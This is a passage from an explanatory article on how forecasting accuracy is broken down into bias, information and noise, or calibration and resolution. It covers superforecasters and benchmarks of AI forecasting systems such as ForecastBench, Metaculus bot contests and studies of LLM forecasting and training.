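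Bias and information are therefore not the same as poor calibration and resolution, respectively. Satopää and colleagues count overconfidence as noise, though it raises REL. In a follow-up paper, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, the same four authors show simulated calibration plots in which bias moves the points up or down and noise tilts them. More information leaves the points on the diagonal and spreads the forecasts out.

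### How the model works

Real forecasters don't reveal which signals they used, so the researchers need a statistical model. In the model, an event happens if the hidden total of all relevant signals, past and future, is above zero. Each forecaster has her own reading of the total, based on the signals she noticed. Bias is the average difference between her reading and the true total. Information, γ, is the covariance between the two, meaning how strongly they move together, and runs from 0 to 1. Noise, δ, is the remaining variance in her reading.

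The model assumes that the hidden totals and readings follow normal distributions, that everyone in a group has the same expected bias, information and noise, and that questions are independent and share a base rate. The last assumption is plainly a simplification, since the real questions ranged from bond yields to Ebola. But forecasts on different questions had an average correlation of only 0.12, and in simulations the method recovered the true values reasonably well when the data broke this assumption or the one about normal distributions.

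The model also has to assume that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise. If a forecaster knew how noisy her reading was, she would make her probabilities less extreme, and they would look just like those of a noise-free forecaster with less information, namely γ²/(γ + δ). No one could then tell the two apart from data on forecasts and outcomes. Satopää and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that people who want a good Brier score will remove any errors they know about. That is plausible, but it makes the distinction between noise and lack of information depend partly on a claim about what forecasters notice in themselves.

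### Where the superforecasters' advantage came from

The researchers applied the model to yes/no questions that were open for at most 180 days. They worded every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, and used the forecasts in place 30 days before each question was settled. The table shows how much each component improved accuracy, as a percentage of the first-named group's expected Brier score.

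| Comparison | Less noise | Less bias | More information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals → trained individuals | 6.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Untrained individuals → untrained teams | 8.3% | 3.7% | 2.0% |
| Trained teams → superforecasters | 16.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% |
| Untrained individuals → superforecasters | 23.5% | 15.0% | 8.1% |

Noise reduction was the largest component every time, and accounted for about half of the superforecasters' advantage over untrained individuals. Even the training, which the project designed to correct biases, worked almost entirely by reducing noise. The estimate for bias is the least certain. The model gives a probability of almost 1 that superforecasters had less noise and more information than untrained individuals, but 0.90 that they had less bias.

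The percentages also depend on a model that fits imperfectly. Its average estimates imply Brier scores of about 0.245 for untrained individuals and 0.13 for superforecasters, but their actual scores were 0.19 and 0.08. The model gets the gap between the groups nearly right, but both implied scores are about 0.05 too high. Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that the noise term could include systematic effects that the model leaves out, though they consider this unlikely after testing it on several kinds of data.

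This is consistent with the earlier finding about resolution, since RES rises both when forecasters know more and when they are less noisy. By the model's estimates, superforecasters had almost twice as much information as untrained individuals (0.60 against 0.32). But RES depends on γ²/(γ + δ), the quantity above that accounts for both information and noise. It is about 0.41 for superforecasters and 0.08 for untrained individuals, a fivefold difference.

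Superforecasters' actual scores also point to high resolution. The model estimates that the status quo changed on about 20% of the questions, which makes UNC about 0.16. Untrained individuals scored worse than 0.16. Superforecasters scored 0.08, so their RES was at least 0.08, or half the maximum.

The reanalysis challenges the popular picture of superforecasters as people who spot clues that others miss. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, described two skills, avoiding noise and finding information, using a question about who would become president of Russia in 2012. The best forecasters avoided noise by staying near 99% for Vladimir Putin when large demonstrations in Moscow lowered the crowd's probability. Some forecasters also found information by noticing that the incumbent, Dmitry Medvedev, made no political use of a plane crash that killed several famous hockey players, as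 he might have if he planned to run. Satopää and colleagues think avoiding noise matters more, and write that "discipline may matter more than creativity here".

### Overconfidence near the deadline

Superforecasters had one weakness in the reanalysis. About ten days before questions were settled, they became more biased than regular trained teams, because their average forecast fell below the base rate. The researchers suspect that some were trying to improve their rank. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 5% chance but states 0.5%. If the event doesn't happen, which she expects 95% of the time, her score improves by about 0.0025. If it does happen, her score gets worse by about 0.09. On average she loses 0.002, which is a small loss for someone who wants to finish first. Under a proper scoring rule, honest forecasts get the best expected score, but they don't necessarily have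 the best chance of winning.

The researchers can't confirm this motive, and one of their supporting figures is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it seems. Of the events to which superforecasters gave an average probability below 5% five days before the question closed, 1% happened. None of the events that trained teams rated that low happened. A rate of 1% is a sign of overconfidence only if the forecasts were mostly below 1%.

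### The company's own comparison

Good Judgment Inc, the project's commercial successor, sells superforecasters' forecasts. *Superforecasters* (Karvetski, 2021), the company's own white paper, compared 219 superforecasters with 14,179 members of the public on 108 questions that ran on both of the company's platforms over six years. On forecasts for the same question on the same day, superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.083 and the public 0.130 (0.166 and 0.259 on the company's 0 to 2 scale).

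Superforecasters did better than the public on both calibration and resolution. Their AUC was 0.950, compared with 0.867 for the public. Their stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 0.014, compared with 0.068 for the public. This measure averages the differences without squaring them, so it is not REL. Much of the public's error came from being too certain, since events they put at about 0.4% happened 6.5% of the time.

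The comparison of Brier scores is fairer than those of calibration and AUC. Karvetski computed the calibration figures from all 167,622 forecasts, without matching them by question and day, and describes no matching for AUC either. Superforecasters made almost 11 forecasts per question, compared with 2.8 for the public. If the extra forecasts came mostly near the end of a question, when the answer was easier to predict, they would have raised the superforecasters' AUC without reflecting greater skill.

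## How AI forecasters are scored

Contests for AI forecasters usually rank them by one average score. The organizers compare that score with the scores of other forecasters, a team of professionals, or the prices on a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. None of these comparisons separates calibration from resolution.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests AI systems on questions that are still open. Some are dataset questions, which a program writes from templates about economic, financial, conflict and Wikipedia data. Others are market questions, which come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets such as Metaculus and Polymarket.

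ForecastBench adjusts Brier scores for difficulty because systems that enter at different times answer different questions. In a simplified example, two systems both score 0.15, but other forecasters average 0.20 on the first system's questions and 0.12 on the second's. The first system did 0.05 better than the others and the second did 0.03 worse, so the first ranks higher. UNC doesn't measure this kind of difficulty, because it depends only on the base rate. Two sets of questions with a base rate of 30% both have a UNC of 0.21, even if one set is about things that are easy to look up and the other is about surprises.

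The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41 for the hypothesis of equal accuracy, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

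These p-values mean the data can't rule out equal accuracy, which is weaker than showing that accuracy is equal. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so comparing them with newer systems relies on statistical extrapolation. The Institute warns that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really dataset questions. It also asks whether the top systems forecast independently or just combine market prices. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest here, but the second objection is serious. ForecastBench lets systems use tools and extra context, and a system that copied a good market's prices would match the market's calibration and resolution without adding information.

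### Metaculus's head-to-head score

Metaculus compares a team of AI bots with a team of ten professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros. It uses the logarithmic score instead of the Brier score. On a yes/no question, the bots' head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / Pros' probability for what happened)

Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the Pros did better. If the bots gave a 60% chance to an event that happened and the Pros gave it 75%, the bots score −22.

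In the spring 2026 contest, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions. The Pros answered 99 of these, and their forecasts were hidden from the bots. Metaculus formed a team of the ten best bots, chosen by their results on the other questions so that luck on the shared questions couldn't get a bot onto the team. Each team's forecast on a yes/no question was the median of its members' forecasts.

Metaculus has reported these results since 2024, and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, adds the latest season:

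| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | not significant (p = 0.935) |

If all the questions had been yes/no, a score of −20.03 would mean that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and a score of −0.26 would mean about 0.3% less. The bots have clearly closed much of the gap since 2025, though the small change between spring and summer 2026 could easily be chance.

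In summer 2026, four individual Pros still beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team didn't help. A team of all 274 scored −12.08.

The same average can also come from very different patterns of wins and losses. In the spring, the Pros beat the bots on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. A difference in calibration alone could produce such a pattern. Suppose the Pros say 95% and the bots say 90% on every question in a set where the event happens 93% of the time. Neither team has any resolution, because each gives every question the same probability. The Pros gain 5.4 points on the bots each time the event happens and lose 69 each time it doesn't, so they win 93% of the questions but lead by only about 0.2 points on average.

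### Scores measured against a market price

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a contest in which AI agents forecast Polymarket questions before a deadline. Its Alpha Score is the market's Brier score minus the agent's, so higher is better. If the market's probability is 60%, the agent's is 80% and the event happens, the Alpha Score is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. An agent that copies the market scores 0.

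On the same questions, Alpha ranks agents exactly as the Brier score does, but it compares them with the market, a harder standard than the base rate. The gap between the agent and the market comes only from RES and REL, as it does for any two forecasters who answer the same questions, so an agent can beat the market by sorting questions better or by being better calibrated. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov illustrate this with a simulation of about 350 forecasts per agent. The simulated agents have the names of real AI models, but the numbers don't measure any real model. UNC is 0.250 throughout, and the terms don't add up exactly because the analysis groups neighbouring probabilities.

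| Simulated forecaster | REL | RES | Brier score | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.0079 | 0.0581 | 0.1995 | 0 |
| Agent that sorts better | 0.0107 | 0.0653 | 0.1945 | +0.0049 |
| Agent with better calibration | 0.0051 | 0.0587 | 0.1960 | +0.0034 |
| Agent that copies the market with errors | 0.0063 | 0.0477 | 0.2072 | −0.0077 |

The first two agents would rank next to each other, although they have different strengths. Recalibration could help the first more, because it has more calibration error to remove.

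Small edges take many forecasts to detect. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that it takes about 350 forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true Alpha of 0.02, and about 1,400 to have the same chance of detecting an Alpha of 0.01. They assume that the agent typically differs from the market by 15 percentage points and that the events have even odds.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), by the same authors, tested five ways of organizing agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, using 100 Polymarket questions and no web search. Three of its five predictions about how each arrangement would affect calibration and resolution held. But with only 100 questions, no difference between two arrangements remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

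### Where the models fall short

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six Claude and Qwen models on 3,000 settled Polymarket questions. Each prompt contained only the question, without news or search results. About half the questions had settled by the end of 2024, and the rest settled on or after June 30, 2025. On the later questions, the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with 0.216 for a constant forecast of the base rate. Newer versions were no better than older ones.

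Li and colleagues report Murphy's terms for only one model, Claude Opus. They don't say which version they used, but its scores are closest to those of Opus 4.6.

| Questions settled | REL | RES | UNC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2024 | 0.023 | 0.048 | 0.233 | 0.207 |
| From June 30, 2025 | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.215 | 0.193 |

On the later questions, the main shortfall was in resolution. Perfect calibration would have improved the score by only 0.012, to 0.181, while RES was 16% of its maximum. The superforecasters in the previous section had a RES of at least half the maximum, but they answered different questions and could read the news. Low resolution is expected from a model without news, because it lacks much of the information that would help it tell cases apart.

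Li and colleagues also conclude that the topic matters far more than the choice of model, because each model's Brier score varies widely between topics. Some of that variation could come from different base rates, and some topics have few questions. On the 34 geopolitics questions, for example, Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.229.

In the biology test by Igoe and colleagues, by contrast, the models ranked hypotheses fairly well and fell short mainly on calibration. This is probably because they were given the experimental results they needed to sort the hypotheses. The Foresight Arena simulation can't settle the matter, because its agents' behavior was chosen in advance.

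Tests of recalibration have also had mixed results. Platt scaling helped in the biology test but not in the study by Yuan and colleagues. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most winning bots average several forecasts, recalibrate the result and keep it within a set range. The makers of winning bots may also do other things better, so this isn't a controlled test.

The logarithmic score favours capping a bot's forecasts when the bot is overconfident. Lowering a 99.9% forecast to 98% loses 1.9 points if the event happens and gains 300 if it doesn't, so it raises the average score if such forecasts fail more than about once in 160 times. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with a company that makes AI forecasting agents, thinks these agents are now close to the best human forecasters but still sometimes too confident.

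### What training changes

AI developers can also use a scoring rule as a reward in training. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 news questions and tested it on 965 others. They gave the model summaries of news published before each forecast date. The model made eight forecasts for each training question, and training made the ones that scored above the average of the eight more likely.

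The researchers repeated this with five strictly proper scoring rules, which all reward honest probabilities but weight mistakes differently. When an event happens, the gap in reward between forecasts of 1% and 10% is nearly six times the gap between 40% and 60% under the logarithmic rule. Under the Brier rule, the first gap is slightly smaller than the second. The same eight forecasts can therefore push the model in different directions depending on the rule.

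In the table, calibration error is the average absolute gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies across ten groups. The last three columns divide the improvement into the bias, information and noise components from the previous section, each as a percentage of the untrained model's expected Brier score. Beta(2,8) gives more weight to errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) to errors near 50%.

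| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error | AUC | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | – | – | – |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 6.1% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 5.8% | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 6.4% | 2.2% | −0.4% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 6.6% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
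| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 3.7% | 3.7% | −1.6% |

Four of the rewards improved the Brier score by similar amounts, and most of the gain came from less bias. The untrained model gave too few low probabilities for a set of questions with a base rate of 28.5%, and training shifted its forecasts downwards. Calibration improved a great deal, while AUC rose only slightly. In the Good Judgment Project, training human forecasters instead reduced noise and barely changed bias.

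Even after training, the models lacked most of the possible resolution. A constant forecast of the base rate would score 0.204 on the test questions, which is the value of UNC, and the best models beat that by only about 0.04.

The table comes from one training run per reward, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the logarithmic and Brier versions three times each, both averaged an AUC of 0.7395, which suggests that the Brier version's lead in the table was luck. But the estimated difference in their errors remained. Training with the Brier reward gave the model more information and more noise, which have opposite effects on discrimination.

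This matters to anyone who can ask a model the same question several times, because combining the answers reduces noise. In the original runs, taking the median of five forecasts raised AUC from 0.751 to 0.771 for the Brier version and from 0.741 to 0.752 for the logarithmic version.

### Answers the model already knows

Researchers often test models on settled questions because they can score the forecasts immediately. But if the outcome was in a model's training data, the model may reproduce it instead of predicting it, which inflates its measured resolution.

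Suppose forecaster A from the running example remembers the outcomes of 20 of the 100 questions, 6 where the event happened and 14 where it didn't. A forecasts 100% for the 6, 0% for the 14, and 30% for the rest. A's RES rises from 0 to 0.042, slightly higher than B's, and REL stays at 0. On new questions, A's RES would fall back to 0. Neither A's calibration nor its overall score would show that the improvement came from remembered outcomes.

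The Opus figures fit this pattern only loosely. Resolution (RES) was 0.048 on the older questions and 0.034 on the newer ones, but the uncertainty intervals overlap, and the two sets contain different questions. Calibration was worse on the older questions, so the overall score was no better there than on the newer ones.

Li and colleagues found a clearer sign that the models remembered past events when they compared heavily traded questions, which tend to concern prominent events, with lightly traded ones. All four Claude models scored better on the heavily traded questions among the older questions, but worse on them among the newer ones. One would expect this if the models remembered famous events but found such events hard to predict when they couldn't recall the outcome.

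Some of the "new" questions had settled before some models' training data ended, because the boundary between old and new questions was the earliest training cutoff among the Claude models. The latest cutoff would have been the safe choice. Sonnet 4.6's training data runs to January 2026, and at least 480 of its roughly 1,150 "new" questions had settled by then. The problem is much smaller for Opus 4.6, affecting about 50 of 1,501 questions.

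Telling a model to ignore what it knows about an outcome does not work reliably, according to earlier research that Li and colleagues cite. ForecastBench, Metaculus and Foresight Arena avoid the problem by collecting forecasts before the outcome is known.

In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) study memory directly. They asked four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, about 1,300 prediction markets that had settled by the start of 2025, and told them to use any memory of the outcome. The resulting Brier scores measure recall rather than forecasting skill.

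For 1,350 markets that were still open, the researchers measured the squared distance between each model's forecast and the market price. This measures agreement with the market rather than accuracy, so a model that forecast better than the market would be penalized for differing from it. Models that correctly recalled similar past events tended to be closer to the price. Perfect recall on the ten most similar past markets predicted a squared distance 0.028 lower than no correct recall.

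Wrong recall of similar events predicted poor forecasts more strongly than no recall did, with coefficients of 0.20 and 0.07. Bhaskara and colleagues caution that poor recall may not be the cause, since better training data on a subject could improve both recall and forecasts.
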